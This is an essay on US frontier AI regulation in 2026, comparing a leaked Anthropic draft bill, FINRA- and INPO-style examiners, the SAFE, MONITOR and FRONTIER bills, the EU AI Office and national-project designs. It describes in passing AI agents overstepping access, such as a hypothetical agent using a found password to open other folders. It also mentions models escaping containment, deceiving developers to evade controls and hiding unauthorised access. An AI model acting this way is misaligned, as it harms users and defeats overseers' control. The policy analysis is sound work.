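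Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, made the most detailed criticism of the draft. His comments appear in a post by the blog thezvi, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argues that two of the draft's provisions would together leave people less protected against catastrophe than they are under existing law. One seems to stop states and their courts from suspending a model, even to prevent an imminent catastrophe. The other would make it very difficult for the federal government to suspend one, because Commerce would have to show in detail that no alternative would prevent the harm.

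Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the judge would owe no deference to Commerce or to the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin complains that the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model in use. This complaint is not his strongest, since a judge would weigh these harms only after seeing evidence of an imminent disaster. The word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle, because a model that has shown a dangerous ability in tests but has not yet hurt anyone may pose a grave risk even if Commerce cannot prove that a disaster is about to happen.

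Hashim's other main objection is that the evaluators could certify themselves. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives, would license them. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, thinks licensing is the bare minimum. Without it, he argues, evaluators will compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. This weakens the argument that competition improves methods, because the company under examination chooses among them. Bullock did praise the draft for keeping evaluators at work continuously and giving them better access to information than the FRONTIER Act would.

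Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He promised to revise the wording on state laws, which he had called "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The new text would make clear that states can still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Cimino defended the judge's role, saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and could be abused, but he accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He said the thresholds came from Californian law and would not reduce a company's liability. He also pointed out that a court could halt a model's internal use, and that a developer would have to report a model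 that broke out of containment and reached outside systems.

Anthropic has its own reasons to fear an agency that can act alone. CNA reported that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Requiring the agency to go before a judge would protect every developer from an official with a grudge, but it would also make it harder for officials to stop a careless developer. It might be better to let Commerce halt a model for a few days on its own authority, and then require it to persuade a judge.

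### A regulator modelled on FINRA

Another proposal would put the examiners into one industry-funded body. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested in July 2026 that the United States create a standards body for frontier AI. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release so that the body could test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one.

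Nguyen and his co-writers think a regulator could reasonably take this form, but that its success depends on several choices nobody has made yet, including how to fund it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds, and many of the ratings proved far too generous. FINRA tries to avoid a similar conflict by giving public representatives more seats on its board than the industry has, though those representatives can develop conflicts of their own over time.

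They propose separating three jobs: writing the specifications for a safe model, building the testing infrastructure, and carrying out the evaluations. AI companies should not fund the specifications, because a developer could then buy an easier definition of "safe". Industry could fund shared testing tools, perhaps through an engineering consortium such as MLCommons. The specifications would need funding from outside the industry every year, and a legislature that provided it could later cut it.

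The choice about secrecy has no parallel in finance. Examining a frontier model, unlike examining a stockbroker, might uncover a new way to attack a power grid. If the intelligence agencies take control of such findings, the public will have little reason to trust the body, but if they stay away, dangerous abilities may go unexamined until a rival state finds them. Nguyen and his co-writers also expect foreign governments to hesitate to accept the judgement of an American body funded by American companies.

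### Three precedents

FINRA itself has a mixed record. Stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to join it, and it can fine or bar them. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. But FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud. A review that FINRA commissioned after his arrest in 2008 found that he had run the fraud through his investment advice business, which was largely outside FINRA's authority. The SEC also missed the fraud, despite repeated warnings, so a purely public examiner might have done no better.

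Like the Accord's auditors, an AI examiner who checks only a published framework, or only three kinds of catastrophe, could honestly pass a model secretly built to serve one person. An examiner's power may also have legal limits. In 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm from the industry before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An American law that gave a private examiner the final power to stop a model might well fail for the same reason.

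The nuclear industry is the most encouraging example. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and owners of other plants realised that one more accident might end the whole industry. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff on loan from other plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps its reports confidential but tells chief executives how their plants compare with others, which makes a bad grade embarrassing. A bad grade also costs the plant money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers grades when it sets premiums.

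Plants became much more reliable over the next two decades, and unplanned reactor shutdowns fell sharply. Joseph Rees, in his history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits much of this to pressure from fellow executives. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the public regulator, also tightened its rules after the accident, so INPO was not solely responsible. Events at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvanian plant, suggest that INPO needed the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In 1987 the commission shut it down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty, and INPO then pressed the owner's board until the company changed its leadership.

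Delegation failed badly in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing paid and managed the employees who approved its work. While designing the 737 MAX, Boeing gave a flight-control program much more power to push the aircraft's nose down, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

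A House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that, in a 2016 Boeing survey, almost 40 per cent of the employees who answered had felt undue pressure while acting for the FAA. Congress responded by requiring the FAA to approve the people who do this work and by forbidding managers to interfere with them. The FAA had always had the legal power to refuse to approve aircraft, but it no longer knew enough about them to use that power well. This is a warning about the most attractive promise of private examination, that the state can manage with a small staff, because those staff must still be good enough to notice when an examiner has missed something.

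As with the nuclear companies, a disaster at any one AI developer could bring harsh rules down on all of them. More importantly, though, AI developers compete for the same customers and have good reasons to hide problems from rivals, whereas most American electricity companies in 1979 had regional monopolies and so lost little by sharing their mistakes and lending one another staff. An AI version of INPO would therefore have to rely less on peer pressure and more on a public regulator.

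The other big difference is that developers can choose their examiner. A nuclear operator that disliked its INPO grade could not switch to a more lenient examiner, but a developer in Illinois, or under the AEGIS draft, could hire a different one the next year. There are only a handful of large developers, so an examiner that loses one client may lose a large part of its income. Cimino said that Anthropic was still considering how to prevent this "evaluator shopping". One fairly simple method would be for the public agency to assign each developer an examiner, collect the fee itself and decide when to replace the examiner.

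## The third view: a public regulator that can stop a model

Under the third view, a public regulator decides what happens after an examiner finds something alarming. Better rules for choosing examiners would not settle that question. The regulator sets the safety standard, has a legal right to inspect models before release, and can hold a model back or shut it down. Private examiners may do much of the testing, but neither they nor the developer can overrule the regulator.

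### Why it might take a state

A private examiner sees only what its contract allows, and the company can decline to renew that contract. A regulator can demand logs, test results and unreleased models by law, and can penalise a company that withholds them. It can also act on what it finds. Miranda Bogen, who worked on responsible AI at Meta and now directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She points to the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

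Companies also have a reason to underrate harm to outsiders. Suppose releasing a model two months early would earn its developer $5 billion, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected damage is $10 billion, so society would do better to wait. But a developer worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion and it would expect to profit from the early release. These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the real odds well. Still, a regulator that answers to the public has some reason to count the $9 trillion in losses that the developer would not bear.

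A state can also stop every developer on its territory at once, which would give the labs the neutral referee they wanted after the Hugging Face attack. If a halt covered all American developers, they would not have to fear losing ground to rivals at home, though they would still fear losing it to China. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, compares AI with social media, which Congress left to regulate itself. He likes the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but wants a law requiring every company to accept them.

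### The suspension of June 2026

The American government has already stopped models without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic cut off access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of restrictions under US export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, says the Commerce Department imposed the restrictions because the models were so good at hacking, and complains that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law".

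He has reason to call this awkward. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018 to keep sensitive goods and technology away from certain foreign countries and people. The Act contains no test of whether Americans can safely use a model, and does not specify what a developer must fix to get the model back. It also exempts Commerce from the usual duty to consult the public on new rules, and removes most of the ordinary grounds on which companies could challenge its decisions in court.

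The suspension came only ten days after Trump's June order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Supporters of a regulator can therefore argue that the United States can already halt models, and that Congress just has to decide whether to write rules for that power.

### Three bills and the draft behind one of them

Congress had started work before the suspension. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept such an override. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos helped to persuade Trahan,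 according to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the override.

Seven weeks later, the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier oversight as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls that fast for Congress on any subject. The July version covered developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and placed extra duties on those that spend the most on AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill replaced the three-year freeze with a narrower ban on new state requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

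On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only weaker state laws. The bill's text was still unpublished a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. They released a draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Schiff announced the third bill, the MONITOR Act, a day later.

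All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Most of this table is based on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators working inside the company | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
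| Who sets standards | The government, with binding force | The regulator, through its conditions for approval | No binding federal safety standards |
| Who may block a model | The Commerce Secretary | The regulator, by refusing approval | The regulator, by stepping in |
| Internal use | Tests come before internal deployment as well as release | Approval is tied to release | Lists recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk |
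| Insiders and weight security | No rule reported | No rule reported | No rule reported |
| State law | Stricter state laws survive | Stricter state laws survive | Stricter state laws survive; weaker ones give way |
| Start date | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | None reported | None reported; the July version allowed 180 days to set up confidential incident reporting |

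The bills differ most in what happens if officials do nothing. MONITOR is a full licensing scheme, so a developer cannot release a model until the regulator approves it. Under FRONTIER, the developer can release the model unless the regulator intervenes. SAFE falls between them, since a model must meet the government's standards, but one that meets them and still looks too dangerous can be released unless the Secretary blocks it. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice.

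FRONTIER lacks binding safety standards, but it could still produce many rules. Charlie Bullock, quoted by thezvi, described the July version's rule-making powers as "very strong". If the revision keeps those powers, the rules would probably cover how examiners and developers carry out assessments, but not how safe a model has to be.

The row on insiders shows a weakness of the whole debate. Hashim and colleagues mention no rules on employees, stolen weights or self-serving executives in any of the three bills. The sponsors' announcement of SAFE, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), covers safety frameworks, incident reports, transparency and models that break out of tests. Government evaluators inside a company might notice a secret training run or careless handling of the weights, but they would be looking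 mainly at what the model can do. They would also be new insiders, as private examiners would be.

### SAFE's limits on the pace of development

SAFE is the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors. Under the draft, CAISI could require a developer to specify and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a certain level of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

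A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities. A developer might, for instance, be allowed to use no more than 30 per cent of its computing power for research into new models. An inspector could check this against data-centre records, although a company might disguise research as ordinary customer traffic. A limit on capabilities would address people's worries more directly, but it needs a reliable measure of capability, and models keep becoming too capable for existing tests to measure. A developer also learns how capable a model is only after training it for a while. CAISI would therefore need to require pauses for testing during a training run, so that the developer could stop before the model exceeded the limit.

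Others have proposed different ways to control the pace of AI development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that on 30 November Amodei proposed that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successors. He also wanted risk assessments before training and government authority to block unsafe models. His proposals go further than the draft bill Anthropic had circulated in October. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A milder proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how far AI systems carry out AI research on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

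The 18-month delay is SAFE's biggest problem. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, most of its measures would take effect in September 2028. Some researchers expect recursive self-improvement as early as the summer of 2027, and although they may well be wrong, a bill designed to control it should allow for the possibility. Some delay is reasonable because officials have to write standards and recruit people who can apply them. Congress could still introduce the input limits first, since these depend less on tests that nobody has designed yet.

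### One fault under three laws

Suppose a developer plans to launch an office agent in six weeks. Its testers allow the agent to edit files in one folder. In about one run in 200, the agent finds a colleague's password in an old document and uses it to open other folders. Nobody has been harmed, and the product team thinks it can fix the problem after launch.

With SAFE fully in force, government evaluators could find the fault because they would test the agent before the company's staff used it. If they missed it, they would still be on site when the testers began discussing it. The evaluators could tell the Commerce Department within days, and the Secretary could block the launch. If the company was already using the agent, the Secretary could also issue an emergency order, though the sponsors intend that power for "serious and immediate danger" and this fault might not qualify. In the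 first 18 months, the Secretary would have the emergency power but probably not the evaluators, and so would depend on the company or a whistleblower to report the fault.

Under MONITOR, the verification organisation would probably be the first outsider to learn of the fault. Commerce would find out when deciding whether to approve the release, perhaps a few weeks after the testers did. It wouldn't have to prove the agent was dangerous, because the developer would need its approval anyway. The product team would have a good reason to fix the fault before launch, but the company might use the faulty agent internally in the meantime.

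A verification organisation would probably also be the first to hear of it under FRONTIER. Commerce could then block the model, but without a federal standard to point to, officials would have to argue that an agent which sometimes opens the wrong folder is dangerous enough to stop, and the company could readily contest that. Federal reporting would also depend on what counts as a reportable incident. The think tank FPF found in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that the June draft covered incidents that harmed nobody but, unlike the state laws, left out models that use deception to evade their developer's controls. If the revised bill has the same gap, an agent that hid its unauthorised access might not trigger a federal report. California could still require one, because the revised bill would not override its stricter law.

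Two narrower bills would do less about this fault. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Both limits would exclude the office agent. They would apparently also exclude the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, because it began inside a test of an unreleased model.

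The American AI Security Act would require developers to show new models to the NSA for 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. The NSA would test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so it might not examine how an agent treats permissions. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* adds that a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. That protects companies from a slow agency, but an understaffed one could let a dangerous model through without making a decision.

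### California's plan

California may create a regulator before Congress does. On 18 November 2026 the state published a report, commissioned by Governor Newsom, that recommends letting the state "cap" recursive self-improvement and issue emergency shutdown orders when a catastrophe is imminent. The plan also includes independent monitors in the labs, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). On 19 November Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, promised to work with the legislature on carrying out the recommendations.

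The plan would go well beyond SB 53, which requires disclosure, and SB 813, which provides for approved examiners, since neither lets anyone stop a model. California is well placed to enforce it because many of the companies and their staff are there. But one state would be making decisions for the whole country, and a developer could move its training to a data centre elsewhere. A shutdown order would work best if it bound the company wherever it kept its computers, and the company would challenge that in court.

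The White House can also put pressure on a state. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February it told the leader of Utah's Senate it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill on AI transparency, which then died there. A federal law that overrides state law is a bigger threat to California's Democrats, who have less reason to care what the president thinks of them. It is therefore important that all three bills in Congress would leave stricter state laws in place.

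### The EU AI Office

The European Union already has a regulator of this kind. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, mostly through its AI Office. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

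These powers suit finished products better than research. An American developer that withdrew a model from Europe could keep using it at home to build the next one. The AI Office would probably learn of the fault in the office agent from the model report that a signatory to the code of practice submits around release. By then the developer might have been using the agent for months.

The European rules are, however, the most explicit about insiders. The code calls for background checks, tight limits on access and isolated environments for models. Developers can decline to sign it, though, and the Act itself only requires "adequate" cybersecurity for models with systemic risk and the hardware they run on. Meta, which refused to sign in July 2025, has to show that its protection is adequate but can use methods other than the code's. An American bill could copy the vetting and access rules fairly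 easily, but it would need other measures to deal with a developer's leaders.

### Who and what to regulate

Some critics fear that a regulator's job would grow, and they can point to Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act. Under the Act, Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would charter the smaller ones. Companies could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure behind them, and their boards would need a union representative, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Most of these ideas have little to do with preventing a catastrophe, and the three bills do not depend on them. Congress can give a regulator a short list of risks and require it to ask for any further powers.

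Others complain that the regulator's job is too small, or that it suits the companies too well. A September paper co-written by Bogen warns of "regulatory moats", or rules that only established companies can afford to follow. It also notes that industry proposals deal mostly with catastrophic risks and may miss harm to civil rights. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have a reasonable answer about newcomers, since the act's main duties are tied to heavy research spending. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says this spares smaller innovators needless red tape. The sponsors have a weaker answer on civil rights. Addressing those harms would require either a wider law or a different agency.

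Definitions are a bigger difficulty, especially for limits on pace. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a company engages in recursive self-improvement when a coding agent improves the company's training software, or only when the agent also runs experiments and picks the best results. Without a clear answer, he doubts that a ban would prohibit anything. He is sceptical of new regulation in general, but he is right about this. Anthropic's engineers already have Claude write most of their code, so a broad definition would outlaw ordinary work, while a narrow one would let a company avoid the ban by having one person approve what the agent does.

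SAFE avoids some of this trouble by letting CAISI limit inputs and set levels of oversight without deciding exactly when self-improvement begins. Officials would still have to define meaningful oversight. They might require that staff can explain why each major experiment went ahead, and test a sample of staff on this. Lorica himself considers short delays for safety testing reasonable. He also supports concrete security rules, monitoring of agents and reports of serious incidents involving internal models, so a regulator could start with those measures while it worked on the definitions.

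### Political pressure

The hardest objection to answer is that a president could use these powers against a company he dislikes. Bullock, who considers Anthropic's draft too weak, concedes that strong rule-making and shutdown powers are the easiest to abuse in this way. The risk is plausible because the Trump administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon when it forced the suspension in June.

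A president could also abuse the power by not using it. In November, Trump lobbied Nvidia's board directly to bring back its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned over his affair with a woman suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him 11 days after he left. A regulator under the Commerce Secretary, who serves at the president's pleasure, might find it difficult to stop a model from a company whose head the president likes.

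Supporters can reply that refusing to create a regulator doesn't remove the danger, since Commerce has already used export law to much the same effect. A statute could make officials give written reasons, limit how long an order lasts and let a judge review it. SAFE's sponsors promise due process, but the protection depends on the final text. A new law would restrain a hostile president only if it also stopped him from using export law instead. Otherwise, he would have two ways to stop a company. Anthropic's draft tries to prevent this by barring every other agency from suspending a model. Moving the regulator out of Commerce and giving its head a fixed term would also help, although the Supreme Court has been making it easier for presidents to dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

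### Prospects after the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. By Lau and colleagues' count, they will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. A bill generally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so if every Democrat supported it, four Republicans would have to join them. The podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes, because Republican voters are about as worried as Democratic ones and several Republican senators already want action.

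The president is a bigger obstacle. Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a veto. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. So far, SAFE has one Republican sponsor and the revised FRONTIER Act has none. Some incoming Democratic committee leaders also oppose a special panel on AI because they want to keep the subject for themselves.

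Smaller measures have a better chance of passing. Lieu wants Congress to pass his kill switch bill before the new members arrive in January. Wiblin suggests that rules against the theft of model weights, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory incident reports might attract large majorities, and that Democrats could put money for CAISI into a spending bill that Trump would find hard to veto. These measures would improve some of the weakest current arrangements, including those against spies, but most of them would not change who has the power to stop a model. Wiblin doubts that Congress will override a veto on anything stronger without another shock at least as big as the Hugging Face attack. In the meantime, he wants California to act and supporters of regulation to draft good legislation, because after a shock Congress would be writing law in a hurry, with an angry public watching.

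## The fourth view: the government runs the most advanced project

Under the third view, a regulator can stop a company's model, but the company still builds it, owns it and chooses what to build next. Supporters of the fourth view think this leaves companies with too much power. They want the government to run the country's most advanced AI project, or at least direct it. The government would then set the standard for a system it controls, check whether the system meets that standard and decide when to stop.

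### The case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an AI investment fund, made the best-known case for a government-run project in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, to make the American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. Whoever commands it would then have the strongest military force in the country. Democracies don't let a chief executive or a private board command nuclear weapons. They rely on elections, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders to keep the government's weapons in check, rather than giving companies weapons of their own. Aschenbrenner argues that these checks have worked for centuries, while the labs' special governance arrangements collapsed at their first test. He presumably means OpenAI's non-profit board, which dismissed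 Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within a week.

Aschenbrenner also doubts that a private company could keep its weights secure if stealing them became the top priority of Chinese intelligence. Researchers would have to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and work in sealed government facilities, and the state would have to guard the data centres. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he predicted that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but outsiders can't easily check the prediction because successful spies would have kept the theft secret. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab already, and warns that a national project would be hard to secure.

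The best argument for a single project is probably that it can slow down. Suppose the United States is a year ahead of China, but five American companies are only weeks apart. None of them can pause for six months without falling behind the other four, but a single national project could pause that long and still be ahead of China. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) counts a single threshold for stopping as a key advantage of a government project. The third view's regulator could impose one too, but Aschenbrenner argues that regulation will be too slow once AI systems are improving their successors, because leaders will face life-or-death decisions every week on ambiguous evidence. He isn't confident that a government would handle this well, but he thinks startups would do worse.

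Five months after his essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) put a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI at the top of its recommendations. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress, approved the report. They wanted multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill the project's orders before others. But they described the programme's purpose as "racing to" AGI, and a government that set up a project to race would find it difficult to use the project's lead for a pause.

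Some current advocates have different reasons. In October 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction while people's jobs and freedom are at stake (*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*). The idea now appeals to people who want to beat China, people who want to slow down and people who want to curb billionaires, and these groups would probably build very different projects.

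Aschenbrenner expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, after a frightening demonstration such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure by itself. The attack on Hugging Face was a milder demonstration of this kind. The US government has so far responded with a voluntary accord and draft bills, but he could still be right about the date.

### Who owns the weights, employs the staff and gives the orders

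People use "nationalisation" for at least three arrangements.

| Form | Who owns the weights | Who employs the researchers | Who gives the orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalisation | The government | The government | Officials under the president |
| One merged public-private project | The companies or a joint venture, on terms the government sets | The companies | Officials, through contracts, and the venture's managers |
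| Government-owned laboratory run by a contractor | The government | The contractor | Officials decide what to build, and the contractor manages the daily work |

Aschenbrenner expects the labs to agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge into one project. He compares this to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He concedes that the arrangement would be unusually private for something so dangerous, because companies that make parts for American nuclear weapons may never possess a finished weapon. An AI company that trains a model has the finished model on its own computers, unless the government owns the computers too.

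The government might not need to buy out any AI companies. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and control how they distribute scarce supplies. Officials could claim so much computing power for the project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether the Act allows this is disputed, especially without the agreement of Congress or the courts.

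Contractors already run the American nuclear weapons laboratories. The University of California managed Los Alamos for the army from 1943, and groups of companies and universities now manage Los Alamos and Livermore for the Energy Department. The staff work for the contractor, which can pay them more than the civil service would, but the weapon designs belong to the government. This arrangement seems to fit the fourth view's aims best, since the government could replace a bad contractor without losing the model. But most of the staff usually stay when the contractor changes, so replacing it may not change how they work.

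### A design for a cautious project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a national project less dangerous, drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She takes no position on whether such a project should exist.

The most important part of her design is a civilian board of technical experts. Congress would give it the power to stop the project from training a model with more computing power than before, and to stop staff from using a new model for particular kinds of research. The technical teams would present a safety case before each major step, such as starting to train a model, using it internally or giving it access to more systems or data. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the step is safe. A supermajority of the board would have to agree. The board mainly guards against AI agents, which could exceed their authority long before the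 public had access to them.

She models the membership on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints up to five experts to that board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The AI board's decisions would be binding, whereas the Energy Department can reject the nuclear board's advice. Finding qualified members would be difficult. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk.

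A board may be too slow in an emergency, so any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once through a designated officer. That officer would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. This arrangement also deals with AI agents, but it gives a saboteur an easy way to disrupt the project. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises the problem and suggests requiring senior approval for any halt of more than an hour, with more senior people approving longer halts.

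An internal audit team would check that staff follow the safety rules and look for faults in the rules. She suggests putting it under a special inspector general, who could demand records and hear from whistleblowers. Team members could also settle technical disputes, with a representative speaking for any employee who wanted to stay anonymous. These arrangements would help guard against careless or dishonest insiders, including managers who hide bad results. They are a weaker check on a president, as Trump showed in January 2025 when he dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once.

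A separate risk-monitoring team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each step. People who manage risks must also consider the benefits of going ahead, which can bias their estimates of the risks. In 1983 the US National Research Council recommended keeping the estimating and managing of risks distinct but not giving them to separate staff, because it feared that the two groups would stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse wants separate staff who meet regularly, because the pressure to beat a rival country would be so strong. The team would help protect against dangerous AI agents and against leaders who want a convenient answer. Its estimates would be rough, though, because nobody has a reliable method for forecasting such disasters.

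Another body would gather intelligence on rival countries and plan for crises. It too would be separate from the builders, who would have a reason to exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. It would prepare for the theft of model weights, threats of war, a Chinese AGI, an American pause and an attempt by people inside the project to seize power. It would therefore help guard against foreign spies and, to some extent, disloyal leaders.

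The design also includes a hard limit on how much AI systems may speed up the project's research. If they made the research 30 times faster, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours reviewing it.

Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A project that followed her rules would probably have to pause, which is the opposite of what the Commission wanted. She largely leaves concentration of power out of her paper, though it is the threat a national project is most likely to make worse. She also says little about non-state actors. A government could keep its best model off the market, but that wouldn't stop criminals from using open-weight models made elsewhere.

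The design doesn't specify who pays for harm, and the US government has a poor record of paying for it. People who lived downwind of American nuclear tests sued over their cancers, but in 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the government was immune. Congress did not set up a compensation scheme until 1990.

### The wartime atomic project as a test

Supporters have in mind something like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The army guarded its sites, censored the mail and kept most workers from learning about anything beyond their own jobs, but spies still got its most important secrets.

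Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain. He began passing secrets to Soviet intelligence in 1941, while working on the British bomb project, and came to the United States with a British team in 1943. The Americans relied on British assurances about him. At Los Alamos he worked on the plutonium bomb, and in June 1945, a month before the first test, he gave a courier a detailed description of it. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, also passed secrets from Los Alamos. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb. Historians usually estimate that the spying saved Soviet scientists a year or two. Fuchs did not confess until January 1950.

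All three men had authorised access. Hall and Greenglass were born in New York, so a ban on foreign staff would have stopped only Fuchs. It would also have excluded Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when he built the first nuclear reactor. Tighter compartments might have limited what each spy learned, but Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, let his scientists discuss their work fairly freely because they solved problems faster that way. An AI project would face the same choice between secrecy and speed. A leak could also do harm sooner. The Soviet Union needed four years and a huge industrial effort to turn Fuchs's information into a bomb, but a state that stole a finished model's weights could run them immediately on whatever chips it had.

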